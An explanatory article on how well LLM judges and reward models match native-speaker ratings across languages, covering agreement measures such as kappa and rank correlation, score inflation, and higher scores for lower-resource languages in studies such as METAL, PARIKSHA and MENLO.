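# The reliability of LLM evaluators across languages

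## LLM judges, low-resource languages and how agreement is measured

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) prompted to grade a text, usually another model's answer, or to pick the better of two answers. Developers use LLM judges to compare chatbots, filter outputs and label training data, because human raters are slow and expensive. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) named the method and reported that OpenAI's GPT-4 agreed with human raters of English chatbot answers about as often as those raters agreed with one another. Researchers soon applied the method to other languages, as many as 37 in a single study, according to the survey *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (Doğruöz and colleagues, 2026), but they have still tested its reliability mostly in English. It is therefore unclear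 how well a judge's verdicts match those of native speakers in languages such as Yoruba or Nepali. A match can also be defined in several ways, and a judge may do well by one definition and badly by another.

### What goes into a judge and what comes out

In pointwise scoring, the judge sees one answer at a time. The prompt contains the user's question, the answer and a rubric, which describes the scale. A template in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) asks the model to write out its reasoning and then give a whole-number rating from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. Rubrics can be much narrower. In *Are Large Language Model-based Evaluators the Solution to Scaling Up Multilingual Evaluation?*, Hada, Gumma and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 rate texts in nine languages on five qualities. One was linguistic acceptability, or whether the text sounds right to a native speaker.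 An unacceptable text scored 0, a text with some oddities 1, and a text with no errors 2. GPT-4 returned a score and a written justification. The team wrote all the instructions in English because earlier work had found that instructions in the language of the text can make results worse.

In pairwise comparison, the judge sees one question with two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. The order of the answers can change the verdict. When Zheng and colleagues showed judges two very similar answers and then swapped them, GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65% of cases and Claude-v1, an early model from Anthropic, in 24%. These figures are weak evidence about current models, but evaluators can correct for order effects with any model by running each comparison in both orders and counting a win only if the same answer wins both times.

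In pairwise comparison, the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems, so 10 chatbots make 45 pairs and 20 make 190. Pointwise scoring avoids this, but it can miss small differences between two answers, and its absolute scores tend to shift when the judge model is replaced. A pairwise verdict also doesn't show how good the answers are, since the winner may be excellent or only the better of two useless answers. Pointwise scores can be converted into pairwise verdicts (the higher score wins, and equal scores tie), but a single pairwise verdict can't be converted back into scores.

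A reward model, which also evaluates answers, is a language model trained on pairs of answers with the better one marked. It outputs a single number instead of text, so it gives no justification. Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of evaluator in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*. Their prompted judges received a rubric and returned a score from 1 to 5. Their reward models received only the prompt and the answer, formatted as a short conversation, so there was no rubric to translate. They returned a number on a continuous, unbounded scale.

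Many reward models learn under the Bradley–Terry model, which turns two scores, r₁ and r₂, into a probability:

P(answer 1 beats answer 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

The formula uses only the difference between the scores. Adding 10 to the score of every Hindi answer would not change any predicted preference between two Hindi answers. Training on pairs within one language therefore teaches the model which answer is better, but does not constrain how high that language's scores are compared with another's.

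Either kind of evaluator can produce AI-labelled preference data. A developer collects prompts, has one or more models write two answers to each, and runs a judge over them. In the pairwise format the judge picks the better answer, and in the pointwise format it scores each answer and the higher score wins. Each resulting record contains the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer. Developers then use these records to train a reward model or another chatbot, possibly without any person having read either answer. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) describes tests of judges that use records of the same form and check whether the judge scores the chosen answer above the rejected one. People made the original choice in some of these tests and GPT-4 did in others, so doing well on them does not always mean agreeing with humans. Doğruöz and colleagues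 distinguish the judge as evaluator from the judge as annotator, but add that the two are getting hard to tell apart, since labels from annotator models often end up in the benchmarks used to evaluate other models.

### Which languages count as low-resource

A low-resource language is roughly one with little text or labelled data for training models, but there is no agreed definition. For *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages*, Nigatu and colleagues (2024) read 150 papers on such languages and found that researchers used several criteria: the amount of data, the number of speakers, the supply of linguists, the existence of basic software and the political standing of the language. A lack of labelled data was the most common criterion, at 39.8%. The number of speakers is a poor guide, since millions of people speak Quechua and researchers still class it as low-resource.

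The most widely cited scheme for classifying languages by their resources comes from *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020). It sorts languages into six classes according to how much labelled and unlabelled data they have. It measures labelled data by counting datasets in two large catalogues, those of the Linguistic Data Consortium and the European Language Resources Association, and unlabelled data by counting Wikipedia pages.

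| Class | Resources | Examples | Languages | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Almost nothing of either kind | Dahalo, Warlpiri | 2,191 | 1.0 billion |
| 1 | Some unlabelled text, almost no labelled data | Cherokee, Bhojpuri | 222 | 1.0 billion |
| 2 | A small set of labelled data | Zulu, Lao, Irish | 19 | 0.3 billion |
| 3 | Strong web presence, too little labelled data | Indonesian, Ukrainian, Hebrew | about 28 | 1.1 billion |
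| 4 | Much unlabelled text, less labelled data than class 5 | Russian, Korean, Vietnamese | 18 | 1.6 billion |
| 5 | Much of both | English, Spanish, Japanese | 7 | 2.5 billion |

The classes are coarse. Dahalo and Warlpiri are both in class 0, but Nigatu and colleagues point out that Warlpiri has four times as many speakers, a stable community and some software of its own, while Dahalo (which they call Numma-guhooni) is endangered. The classes also rest on counts that predate current language models, which learn mostly from unlabelled text, and a language may have gained a lot of that text since 2020.

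The main alternative measure of a language's resources is its share of web text. Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, publishes the share of its pages in each language, as identified by an automatic detector, and Zhou and colleagues used this figure. Because the share is continuous, researchers can look for a trend across languages without first dividing them into low- and high-resource groups. It is also closer to what a language model learns from than a count of catalogued datasets. However, it depends on the detector identifying languages correctly, and it doesn't account for text quality or the supply of labelled data.

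When a study does define which languages are low-resource, the cutoff affects what it seems to have found. Doğruöz and colleagues examined 33 papers that used LLM judges in multilingual work. Of these, 19 covered at least one low-resource language if classes 0 to 3 are counted as low-resource, but only 13 did if class 3 is excluded.

Claims about LLM judges also depend on how "low-resource" is defined. Hada and colleagues call Czech "lower-resource" and report that GPT-4 was a weaker judge there, but Czech is in class 4. By the cut-off that Doğruöz and colleagues use, the study contains no low-resource languages, so its result could be read either as a warning about languages with fewer resources or as no evidence about them. The opposite mistake is probably more tempting, which is to assume that a judge that does well in Indonesian and Hebrew, both in class 3, will also do well in languages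 with fewer resources. Its success in class 3 is very little evidence of how it would do in Zulu, let alone Warlpiri. The limited coverage of the 33 papers makes this worse. Low-resource languages made up at least half of the languages studied in only eight of them, and six of those eight dealt mainly with South Asian languages. None of the 33 included an Indigenous American or Pacific Island language.

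### Percentage agreement, kappa and rank correlation

The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of answers that the judge and the native speakers label the same way. It is easy to misread because it depends on which cases are counted. On the first-turn questions of MT-bench, a set of 80 English two-turn questions, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human raters in 66% of 1,343 votes when ties were included and 85% of 859 votes when they were excluded. Human raters agreed with each other 63% of the time with ties and 81% without. A random judge would reach 33% with three possible verdicts and 50% with two, so raw percentages should be reported with both the chance level and the rate of agreement between humans.

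Those chance levels assume that a random judge picks each verdict equally often. When nearly all answers are good, chance agreement is far higher. Kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

"Observed" is the share of answers on which the raters agree. "Expected" is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random at their own usual rates. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Cohen's kappa is for two raters. Fleiss' kappa is used for more than two, and calculates expected agreement from the pooled rates of all raters.

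Suppose native speakers accept 95 of 100 answers and reject 5. Judge A also accepts 95. It agrees with the native speakers on 92 acceptances and 2 rejections, for 94% agreement. By chance, the two would both accept 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025 of the answers and both reject 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, so expected agreement is 0.905. Kappa is therefore (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.37.

Judge B accepts everything. It agrees on all 95 good answers and on none of the bad ones, for 95% agreement. Expected agreement is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.95, so kappa is exactly 0. Judge B cannot tell a good answer from a bad one, and it has the higher percentage agreement. (Fleiss' version gives about −0.03 here, which is why published kappas for very lenient judges sometimes dip just below zero.)

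Kappa depends on the mix of good and bad answers as well as on the judge. A hypothetical Judge C that labels 90% of good answers and 90% of bad ones correctly will agree with native speakers 90% of the time, whatever the mix. Its kappa is 0.80 on 500 good and 500 bad answers, but about 0.43 on 950 good and 50 bad ones. Kappas from two languages are therefore hard to compare if the answers in one language were mostly good and those in the other were mixed. When there are few bad answers, a few errors can also change kappa a lot. If Judge A had made one fewer error of each kind, its kappa would have been 0.58 instead of 0.37.

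Both problems appear in real data. In the English part of the study by Hada and colleagues, when GPT-4 scored all five qualities in one prompt, its scores matched the majority of three annotators with a weighted F1 of 0.97, averaged over tasks and qualities, but a kappa of 0.15. (Weighted F1 is an accuracy measure from 0 to 1 that, like percentage agreement, gives most weight to the most common label.) For problematic content, such as offensive text, the F1 was 1.00 and the kappa 0.00. This result resembles Judge B's, but the texts contained almost no problematic content for any judge to catch, and the three annotators themselves had a kappa of only 0.11 on that quality. Hada and colleagues warn that kappa can mislead on data as skewed as theirs. They also say they cannot tell how much of the high agreement comes from good judging and how much from GPT-4's habit of giving high scores, which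 most of the texts deserved.

The kappa among human annotators is a useful baseline in such cases, because skew lowers it too. Over all the English texts, the annotators' kappa was 0.47, while the kappa between GPT-4 and the annotators' majority label was 0.15. The comparison is rough, because the first figure covers three raters and the second covers two, but it suggests a gap that is barely visible in the F1 scores (0.98 and 0.97). Reporting the rare label separately also helps, since it shows that Judge A caught two of the five bad answers and Judge B caught none.

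For scores on a scale, researchers often use a rank correlation instead. Spearman's version replaces each score with its rank and then computes an ordinary (Pearson) correlation on the ranks. With n answers, no ties, and d the difference between an answer's two ranks,

rho = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Spearman's coefficient runs from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for the same order. Because it depends only on order, it stays the same if a judge scores every answer one point too high. The relation also doesn't have to be linear. Zhou and colleagues correlated reward scores with each language's share of the web and got −0.81 by Spearman and −0.58 by Pearson from the same data, as one would expect if one quantity falls fairly steadily as the other rises, but along a curve. Pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the judge puts the better answer first, is also unaffected by the level of the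 scores.

### Four properties that come apart

These measures track different properties of a judge. Agreement with native speakers is how often the judge gives an answer the same score or label as they do. Score level is how high the judge's scores are. A judge shows score inflation when it scores answers higher than native speakers do, and a language offset when it scores the same content higher in one language than in another. Discrimination, measured by rank correlation and pairwise accuracy, is how well the scores separate better answers from worse ones within a language. Cross-language consistency is how often the judge gives the same verdict on the same content in different languages.

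A hypothetical example shows that one property does little to guarantee another. Four English answers are faithfully translated into a language X, and native speakers of the two languages give them the same ratings on a scale from 1 to 5. Three LLM judges then score both versions.

| Answer | Native speakers | D, English | D, X | E, English | E, X | F, English | F, X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
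| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Mean | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

Judge D is perfect in English. In X, it ranks the four answers perfectly but scores each one a point too high. Whether it is consistent across languages depends on the format, because its verdicts on all six possible pairs are the same in both languages, but its scores for all four answers are different.

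Judge E has the right average in both languages and gives identical scores in both, so it would pass a check of score level or consistency. But its scores are nearly worthless. It orders two of the six pairs correctly, orders two wrongly and ties the other two, for a rank correlation of 0. It still matches native speakers exactly on one answer in four in X, which is more than Judge D does there.

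Judge F ranks perfectly and is perfectly consistent, but it inflates every score by a point. It has no language offset, so a comparison between languages would not reveal this error, which only ratings from native speakers expose.

If a developer accepts every answer that scores 3 or more, native speakers' scores would pass answers 3 and 4. Judge D passes those two in English and three answers in X. Judge F passes three in both languages. Judge E passes the right number of answers, but it passes 2 and 3 and rejects answer 4, the best of the four.

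The four properties are partly related. In a case like this one, a judge that matched native speakers on every answer in every language would also have the other three. Actual judges match native speakers only part of the time, so a figure for one property doesn't determine the others. The properties also require different data to test. Consistency and language offset require only parallel content (the same prompts and answers in several languages), so they are the easiest to study in languages where native-speaker raters are hard to find. Agreement and score inflation require native-speaker ratings in each language. Discrimination requires pairs of answers in which one is known to be better. Researchers can get these by translating an English test set, provided the better answer remains better in translation.

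Some real evaluators behave like Judge D. Zhou and colleagues found evaluators with pairwise accuracy above 90% whose acceptance rates under one fixed threshold differed widely between languages.

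## How closely LLM judges match native-speaker ratings

The most direct way to test an LLM judge is to compare its ratings with native speakers' ratings of the same answers. Hada and colleagues ran an early test of this kind in 2023, with GPT-4 as the judge. Their 7,373 texts came from a writing application, also running on GPT-4, that could draft a document from a short prompt, continue or connect existing passages, or summarise a document. Three annotators rated each text on five qualities, producing more than 20,000 human judgments, and GPT-4 rated the same texts on the same qualities.

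| Language | Class | F1 among annotators | F1, GPT-4 and annotators | Kappa among annotators | Kappa, GPT-4 and annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 5 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.44 | 0.01 |
| Czech | 4 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.46 | 0.05 |
| Chinese | 5 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.35 | 0.00 |
| Brazilian Portuguese | 4 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.52 | 0.11 |
| French | 5 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| Spanish | 5 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.32 | 0.04 |
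| Italian | 4 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.41 | 0.06 |
| German | 5 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.07 |
| English | 5 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.47 | 0.15 |

All figures are averages over the three tasks and five qualities, and GPT-4's columns compare its scores with the annotators' majority score. By F1, GPT-4 looks almost as reliable as a native speaker in English and German and clearly less reliable in Japanese and Czech. It does much worse by kappa, with agreement at or near chance in Japanese, Chinese and Spanish, where the annotators reached 0.32 to 0.44 among themselves. Most of the texts were good, which lowers kappa and raises F1, so GPT-4's actual reliability is probably somewhere between what the two measures suggest.

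GPT-4 and the annotators both gave most texts the top score, but they differed on the texts that divided the annotators. In Brazilian Portuguese and Chinese, the annotators split on 26% of the ratings on a scale from 0 to 2, and GPT-4 almost never gave a 0 or a 1 in those cases. Japanese and Czech followed the same pattern. A top score isn't necessarily wrong there, since two of the three annotators may have given one too, and the researchers acknowledge that it is unclear what a judge should do when people disagree. But developers most need a judge for borderline texts, and one that gives nearly all of them the top score makes a system look good where native speakers have doubts.

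Changing the prompt helped little. Asking about one quality at a time raised kappa from 0.12 to 0.20 in French but only from 0.01 to 0.02 in Japanese. Adding examples with human scores made no significant difference. Longer descriptions of each quality slightly reduced both GPT-4's tendency to give high scores and its agreement with the annotators.

The study includes no low-resource languages, although its abstract makes recommendations about them. Within resource classes 4 and 5, the gap between GPT-4 and the annotators isn't consistently wider in the lower class. It is widest in Japanese (class 5), and the same in Italian (class 4) as in Spanish (class 5). Differences in script match the results slightly better, since Japanese and Chinese have two of the three widest gaps, but two languages are too few to establish a pattern.

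### Judging how a text sounds and what it says

The next step was to collect texts of more varied quality. For *METAL*, Hada, Gumma and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write two summaries of each of 1,000 articles, 100 in each of ten languages. One summary was meant to be good and the other bad, and the researchers kept one at random. Three trained native speakers rated each summary on the same five qualities as in the 2023 study. Their kappa was above 0.6 for every language and quality, except in a few cases where almost all the labels were the same.

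The plan partly worked. The raters gave 33% of the summaries the lowest score for task quality (how well the summary captures the article) and 49% the highest, a much better spread than before. For linguistic acceptability, GPT-4's deliberately bad summaries did almost as well as the good ones, with 62% getting the top score against 65%. Only 5% of all summaries contained problematic content, so the dataset is still of little use for testing whether a judge can catch it.

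The table shows weighted F1 for the two qualities that differ most from each other, with GPT-4 working from detailed instructions.

| Language | Linguistic acceptability, among raters | Linguistic acceptability, GPT-4 and raters | Task quality, among raters | Task quality, GPT-4 and raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 0.81 | 0.22 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Japanese | 0.95 | 0.47 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Hindi | 0.87 | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.66 |
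| Turkish | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| French | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Arabic | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| Russian | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Chinese | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Swahili | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| English | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.59 |

The gap between LLM judges and native speakers in English is the smallest of any language on linguistic acceptability but the second largest on task quality. The common assumption that judges are at their best in English therefore holds here only for how a text sounds. A plausible explanation is that judging whether a summary covers an article mostly requires following the meaning of both, while judging whether a Bengali sentence sounds translated requires something closer to a native speaker's sense of the language.

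GPT-4 did worst in Bengali, where its F1 for general content quality was also only 0.26, compared with 0.82 among the raters themselves. GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older and weaker model, did better on both qualities in Bengali, with 0.44 and 0.54. It often chose the middle score, while GPT-4 tended to give the top score when the raters were split. This difference may explain why GPT-3.5-Turbo matched the Bengali ratings better, since it is unlikely to be better at Bengali.

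The results don't follow resource classes either. Swahili is in class 2 of the scheme by Joshi and colleagues, below Bengali in class 3 and Japanese in class 5, yet GPT-4 came close to the Swahili raters on every quality except problematic content. This is encouraging, but it is based on 100 summaries. If the raters gave mostly top scores, a judge that tends to give high scores, as GPT-4 does, would match them even if it couldn't judge Swahili at all.

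### The human ceiling

On task quality in Russian and Swahili, GPT-4 agreed with the raters more than the raters agreed with one another. This seems impossible if human agreement limits how well a judge can do. The argument for this limit is that when two native speakers give the same score to only 80% of answers, the other 20% have no settled score, so a judge can be faulted only for agreeing less often than native speakers do.

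GPT-4 could pass the ceiling because the two figures measure different things. The raters' F1 in METAL compares one individual with another. GPT-4's compares it with the majority of three, which is a steadier target. Suppose three native speakers label answers as acceptable or not, and each makes mistakes on 10% of them, independently of the others. Two of them will agree on

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

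of the answers. Their majority will be right on

0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972

of them. A judge that also makes mistakes on 10% of answers will then match the majority on

0.9 × 0.972 + 0.1 × 0.028 ≈ 0.88

of them. It is exactly as good as each native speaker and seems to beat them by six points. A judge with mistakes on 16% of answers would score 0.82 and seem to be their equal.

Real raters often misjudge the same difficult answers, which makes their majority less reliable than in this example and the judge's advantage smaller, but the comparison still favors the judge. A judge that falls well short of the ceiling, as GPT-4 did on Bengali, is therefore worse than a native speaker, and even one that reaches it may be. A fairer test would leave out one rater at a time and compare both that rater and the judge with the remaining raters.

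Native speakers can also agree on a wrong rating. One Hindi summary in METAL said that a president had praised a violent incident that he had condemned. One rater pointed this out in a comment and another called the summary very bad, but all three raters gave it full marks for task quality. GPT-4 and Google's PaLM2 gave it 0, and Hada and colleagues had to count this as an error by both judges. Such cases are probably rare among trained raters, but they mean that some of a judge's disagreement with native speakers comes from the raters' mistakes.

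When LLM judges and native speakers disagree, the judges' written justifications don't show which rating is right. PaLM2 gave an Arabic summary the top score for linguistic acceptability while writing that it lacked "natural rhythm and intonation". It also marked down a Chinese summary for adding no information to the original article, though a summary shouldn't add any.

### Choosing the better answer and scoring a single one

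METAL tested only pointwise scoring, on summaries of articles that someone else had chosen. In *PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024), native speakers of ten Indian languages wrote their own questions. Each language had 20, with five on health, five on finance and ten on local culture. One Telugu question, for example, was why a girl's parents traditionally pay for the birth of her first child. The researchers put the questions to 30 models, testing 12 to 20 in each language.

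The raters worked on smartphones for Karya, an Indian data company that recruits in rural and marginalised communities. They chose between two answers in 21,690 comparisons and rated 2,880 single answers for linguistic acceptability, task quality and hallucination (made-up content). Three people judged each item, making about 90,000 judgments in all, and GPT-4 judged the same items. The table gives agreement as Fleiss' kappa, and the GPT-4 columns again compare its judgments with the combined verdict of the three people.

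| Questions | Pairwise, among raters | Pairwise, GPT-4 and raters | Pointwise, among raters | Pointwise, GPT-4 and raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| Health and finance | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.37 |
| Cultural | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

GPT-4's agreement with the raters came within 0.05 of the raters' agreement with one another when GPT-4 picked the better of two answers, but fell 0.18 short when it scored answers one at a time. The raters also found scoring single answers harder, partly because they had to search online to check for made-up facts, but their agreement with one another dropped only slightly. In raw percentages, GPT-4 agreed with the raters on 69% of comparisons and 61% of single scores, while the raters agreed with one another on 70% of both.

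In pointwise scoring, native speakers agreed with each other almost as much on cultural questions (kappa 0.47) as on the others (0.49), while GPT-4's agreement with them fell from 0.37 on the other questions to 0.24 on cultural ones. Disagreement among the raters therefore explains little of GPT-4's poor results on cultural questions. Watts and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 lacked the cultural knowledge. Their finding about hallucinations is consistent with this. When the raters had marked both answers in a pair as containing made-up content, GPT-4 still named a winner 87% of the time, compared with 53% for the raters.

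Agreement also varied by language. In the pairwise comparisons, GPT-4 agreed with the raters at least as well as they agreed with one another in Hindi and Kannada, and it did worst in Marathi, Bengali and Punjabi. In pointwise scoring, it did worst in Bengali and Odia. The raters agreed with one another to a similar degree in all ten languages in pointwise scoring, so the weaker results in Bengali and Odia were due to GPT-4.

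GPT-4 agreed with human judges more closely on rankings of whole models than on single verdicts. Watts and colleagues ranked the models in each language once from the human judgments and once from GPT-4's, then compared the two rankings with Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau averaged 0.76 for the pairwise rankings, which means that about 88% of model pairs were in the same order, and 0.65 for the pointwise rankings. In Marathi, the pairwise tau was 0.82, even though GPT-4's single verdicts there were among its worst. Rankings match better because many of a judge's errors cancel out over hundreds of comparisons. This makes an LLM judge more useful for building a leaderboard than for providing individual verdicts to train a model on.

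Later models haven't removed the difference between the two formats. *MENLO* (Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues, 2025) collected 6,423 prompts across 47 language varieties, with two answers to each prompt. Native speakers translated the prompts from English templates and added local details. One prompt asks how to politely request a second helping at a friend's family gathering. At least three native speakers from the relevant region rated each answer from 1 to 5 for fluency, tone, local tone or local accuracy, giving 81,014 ratings in total.

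Whitehouse and colleagues then tested eight judges, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1. Each judge graded answers either alone or alongside the other answer to the same prompt. The judges never named a winner, so the researchers inferred a win, loss or tie from the two grades and checked it against the native speakers' ratings.

| Judge | Preference accuracy, graded alone | Preference accuracy, graded side by side |
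|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 41.7% | 59.2% |
| o3 | 45.1% | 58.7% |
| GPT-4o | 42.9% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 40.5% | 57.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.9% | 50.5% |

Grading two answers side by side raised every judge's preference accuracy by 10 to 18 points. It also made the grades match native speakers' ratings better, and helped more than adding three graded examples to the prompt. A second answer seems to give the judge something to compare the first with. Part of the gain in preference accuracy may also come from having fewer ties. A judge that grades two answers separately will often give both the same grade, which counts as wrong whenever native speakers preferred one. Detailed rubrics helped judges that saw one answer at a time but made little difference to those that saw two.

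Even the best of these figures is modest, since chance alone would give about 33%. A larger model isn't always a better judge. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, came within about two points of GPT-4.1, while the larger Llama-3.1-8B fell almost nine points short of it. Newer judges may do better. Further training also helped, and a version of Llama 4 Scout that Whitehouse and colleagues trained on their own ratings reached about the same level of agreement as human annotators. But that is an average over 47 varieties, all widely used languages or their major variants, including several kinds of English, Spanish and Portuguese. A judge could reach that average and still do badly in the languages with the least data.

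Agreement among human raters, which sets the ceiling for a judge, was much higher in MENLO than in PARIKSHA. MENLO's raters reached 0.84 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance like kappa but can also handle missing ratings. This is not directly comparable with the 0.54 in PARIKSHA because the statistics and tasks differ, but the raters differed too. Whitehouse and colleagues screened out unreliable annotators and had one or two experts per language give the others feedback, while most of PARIKSHA's raters had never worked with a language model's answers before. The ceiling therefore depends on how researchers select and train their raters as well as on how clear-cut the answers are. A judge can look close to human level when compared with loosely trained raters because those raters agree so little with each other.

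### How far the scores exceed native speakers' scores

Agreement figures show how often a judge differs from native speakers, but not whether it scores higher or lower. In PARIKSHA, GPT-4 tended to score higher. Each answer could earn up to 2 points for linguistic acceptability, 2 for task quality and 1 for containing nothing made up. Watts and colleagues list the average scores from the raters and from GPT-4 for every model in every language. The score inflation in a language is GPT-4's average over all the models minus the raters' average.

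| Language | Raters' average (0–5) | GPT-4's average (0–5) | Inflation | Kendall's tau, pointwise rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odia | 1.21 | 3.17 | 2.0 | 0.53 |
| Bengali | 2.05 | 3.73 | 1.7 | 0.43 |
| Gujarati | 1.96 | 3.47 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Malayalam | 2.00 | 3.47 | 1.5 | 0.66 |
| Tamil | 2.41 | 3.88 | 1.5 | 0.60 |
| Marathi | 2.11 | 3.46 | 1.4 | 0.82 |
| Kannada | 2.54 | 3.65 | 1.1 | 0.55 |
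| Punjabi | 2.45 | 3.39 | 0.9 | 0.54 |
| Hindi | 3.49 | 4.27 | 0.8 | 0.67 |
| Telugu | 2.94 | 3.56 | 0.6 | 0.91 |

GPT-4 scored the answers higher than the raters did in all ten languages, by 0.6 to 2.0 points on a five-point range. The gap was smallest in two of the three languages where the raters scored the answers highest, and largest in Odia, where they scored them lowest. Resource class again explains little, since Telugu had the smallest gap and is in class 1.

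Such inflation hides differences between languages. Native speakers rated GPT-4o's answers an average of 4.95 in Hindi, 3.15 in Kannada and 2.55 in Odia, while GPT-4 as judge gave them 5.00 in all three. A developer who relied on GPT-4's scores would conclude that GPT-4o served speakers of all three languages equally well.

Score inflation can also hide differences between models within a language. In Bengali, GPT-4 gave five models a perfect average of 5.00, while the raters' averages for them ranged from 2.05 to 4.35. This probably explains much of the low Kendall's tau in Bengali, because a judge can't rank models that it gives the same score. But inflation and poor ranking don't always occur together. GPT-4 inflated scores more in Marathi than in Punjabi, yet its ranking of the models was much closer to the raters' in Marathi.

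Some of the inflation may come from differences in the instructions. The raters could mark an answer as gibberish, which gave it the lowest score on everything, but GPT-4 had no such option. To assess hallucination, the raters had to check whether the answer contained anything untrue, while GPT-4 had to check whether it was consistent with the input. The input was only a short question, so an answer could contain several false claims and still pass GPT-4's check.

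These differences can't explain everything, because the scores for language alone show the same pattern. The raters gave GPT-4's own Bengali answers an average of 0.80 out of 2 for linguistic acceptability, while GPT-4 as judge gave them 2.00. Watts and colleagues looked through examples and found that GPT-4 was worse than the raters at spotting grammatical mistakes in Indian languages.

That example raises the possibility that GPT-4 favours its own writing. Watts and colleagues compared the pairwise rankings of 11 models that appeared in most of the languages. GPT-4 placed itself 1.4 positions higher on average than the raters did, the largest rise of any model, and they read this as evidence of self-preference. But Gemma 7B, a small Google model with no connection to GPT-4, rose by 1.3 positions, so something other than self-preference can produce a rise of that size. GPT-4o, which is closely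 related to GPT-4, rose by only 0.6. A proper test would check whether a second judge, from another developer, also placed GPT-4 higher than the raters did.

A judge can also overstate how much a model has improved. Whitehouse and colleagues trained a judge on their native-speaker ratings and used it as a reward model to improve the language skills of Qwen3-4B. Human raters confirmed that the answers got better, but the gain measured by LLM evaluators was 0.6 higher than the one measured by human raters. Subtracting a fixed amount from the judge's scores would not have corrected this, because a constant inflation would already have cancelled out when comparing the model before and after training.

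## Higher scores for the same content in lower-resource languages

In PARIKSHA, GPT-4 overrated answers far more in Odia than in Telugu. But the answers in the two languages were different texts, so the gap may come from the answers rather than the language. Measuring how much language alone shifts scores requires the same content in each language.

Zhou and colleagues measured language offsets in 23 languages and found that evaluators tend to score the same answer higher in languages with less text on the web. They used answers from RewardBench, an English test set in which every prompt has a better and a worse answer, and from its translated version, *M-RewardBench* (Gureja, Miranda and colleagues, 2024). The test set has four categories: Chat (everyday requests), Chat-Hard (pairs meant to mislead an evaluator), Safety (dangerous requests, and harmless ones that look dangerous) and Reasoning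 (mathematics and code). Each evaluator scored about 100 answers per category in each language. Zhou and colleagues used only the worse answer from each pair, because better answers tend to score near the top of the scale, which hides differences between languages.

Four of the evaluators were prompted judges: Aya Expanse 32B, Qwen 2.5 72B, Llama 3.1 70B and M-Prometheus 14B. Of these, only M-Prometheus was trained specifically to judge in many languages. All four received their instructions in the language of the answer and returned a whole number from 1 to 5 without an explanation. The other four evaluators were reward models. URM-LLaMA and Skywork-LLaMA are built on Llama 3.1 8B, BTRM-Qwen on Qwen 2 7B and Skywork-Gemma on Gemma 2 27B.

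### The size and direction of the shift

The table gives average scores for eight of the 23 languages. Because the reward models use different scales, Zhou and colleagues normalised the scores, so 0 is roughly the average over all languages.

| Language | Class | Aya | Qwen | M-Prometheus | Llama | All four judges | Reward models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 4 | 4.32 | 3.57 | 3.18 | 3.77 | 3.71 | 0.22 |
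| Greek | 3 | 4.08 | 3.25 | 3.10 | 3.63 | 3.51 | 0.54 |
| Persian | 4 | 4.09 | 3.34 | 2.95 | 3.62 | 3.50 | 0.17 |
| Japanese | 5 | 4.00 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 3.64 | 3.46 | −0.14 |
| Hebrew | 3 | 4.00 | 3.24 | 2.71 | 3.84 | 3.44 | 0.29 |
| Indonesian | 3 | 4.06 | 3.16 | 2.53 | 3.46 | 3.30 | −0.38 |
| English | 5 | 3.84 | 2.97 | 2.92 | 3.28 | 3.25 | −0.54 |
| Italian | 4 | 4.00 | 3.05 | 2.50 | 3.25 | 3.20 | −0.07 |

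The judges' average scores differ most between Hindi and Italian, by 0.51 points. Zhou and colleagues put the typical shift between languages at 0.4 to 0.5 points. Much of the spread comes from Hindi, since the other 22 languages lie within 0.31 points of one another. The spread was widest in Chat-Hard, where the judges' averages ranged from 3.31 in French to 4.08 in Hindi.

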